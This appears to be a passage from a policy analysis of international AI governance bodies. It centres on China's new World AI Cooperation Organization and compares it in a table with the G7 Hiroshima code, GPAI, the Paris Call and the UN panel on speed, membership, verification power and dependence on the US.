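China is building a separate centre for AI cooperation. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Brazil, Serbia, Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders. At least seven more countries signed on 31 July: Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, 2026). The organization now has at least 36 signatories, a little over half the number of members in the Friends Group.

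China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organization as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, so the UN's leadership doesn't seem to have treated the organisation as a threat. Premier Li Qiang warned of an AI "monopoly" when he presented the plan in 2025. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* interpreted the organisation as a challenge to American influence over the rules. The organisation offers countries support including training, research partnerships and shared open-source models.

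For a developing country, these benefits are more immediate than those of a questionnaire about risk management. A health ministry that needs a model in a local language can use a free one straight away, while a Hiroshima report only describes how another organisation behaves. The Chinese offer can therefore appeal to countries that aren't hostile to the West.

Several governments already work with both sides. Brazil and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI as well as to the new organisation, and Vietnam supports the Hiroshima process. They have no obvious reason to choose, because these memberships impose no conflicting rules. That could change if the new organisation wrote its own safety standards. A developer in Brazil might then face one test that its government had accepted in Shanghai and another that its European customers preferred.

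Sharing open models is the most likely source of disagreement. The Paris signatories worry about people removing safeguards from downloaded models, while the Shanghai body intends to help distribute open models. These positions are compatible if the models come with good evaluations and clear warnings. Brazil or Serbia would be well placed to propose this, since each could raise it in Shanghai and at the OECD.

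Companies and voluntary bodies have no reported role in the new organisation. Its members are states, and none of the announcements mentions observers from industry or civil society. Concordia AI, a PAI partner with an office in Beijing, could at least find out whether the organisation plans to consult outsiders. The Forum's prospects are worse, given its members' reported efforts to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models.

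### Comparing the links

| Link | Speed | Who takes part | Power to verify | Dependence on the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code with OECD reporting | 15 months from code to questionnaire | G7 governments; reporters from 11 countries | None | High, because the US helps to control the code and is home to most of the leading developers |
| Global Partnership on AI in the OECD | Four years from launch to merger | 44 members, mostly OECD countries | None over companies | Moderate, because the US belongs to the OECD |
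| Friends Group and Partners' Community | Seven months from code to first circle | 66 countries and regions, 38 organisations | None | Low for governments |
| Paris Call | Agreed at a one-day meeting | 18 leaders and 11 companies by Macron's count | Only what national authorities already have | High, because Google and Meta are also missing |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | First Dialogue in July 2026 | Every country can take part | None so far | Low for discussion, high for oversight of developers |
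| World AI Cooperation Organization | About a year from announcement to signing | At least 36 countries | None reported | None for its own work |

Guterres's deadline looks less unrealistic next to the Chinese example, in which governments went from Li's announcement to a signed agreement in about a year. But those 29 governments had chosen to take part, and as far as anyone has reported, the organisation they set up has no power over developers. A UN framework with independent oversight would need the consent of governments that dislike the idea. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the most recent White House accord as focused mainly on self-regulation, which suggests that the US government is one of them.

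The links that spread fastest required very little of participants. A government can join the Friends Group without changing a law, and a company can sign the Paris Call and rely on the words "where appropriate". New members in either are therefore weak evidence of progress. Better evidence would be the first evaluation in the Paris repository, or the first Hiroshima report from a country that can't file one now.

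None of the links gives anyone new power to check a company's claims. The European Commission can already enforce the AI Act, and a government institute can test a model if the developer allows it. An intergovernmental body could help most by sharing test results between countries. If a British test of a model for biological risk appeared in the Paris repository in a format that Japan and Canada accepted, the developer wouldn't have to go through three similar tests. Countries with no institute of their own could also read results they couldn't have produced.

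American companies can take part in voluntary initiatives without their government, as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did in Paris. Their participation is enough for sharing information and writing common definitions, but not for independent oversight, because an inspector from another country would need the company's permission or an American law to examine a model in California. A proposed link that involves only publishing or comparing information can therefore go ahead without the US government, while one that involves inspections should include a plan for getting access.

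Conditions on sales are the main alternative to American cooperation. Mottley's kill switch and Macron's proposal on market access both use a government's power over what companies may sell in its territory. Barbados is too small a market for a leading developer to redesign a product for, but the Paris governments together are large enough, especially if they put the same conditions into their own purchasing contracts, which most of them could do without a treaty. They would need to agree on what evidence a seller must provide, and a completed Hiroshima report with answers on the Paris promises would be a reasonable minimum. Google already files Hiroshima reports and could meet the condition with little extra work, while Meta would have to start filing them.
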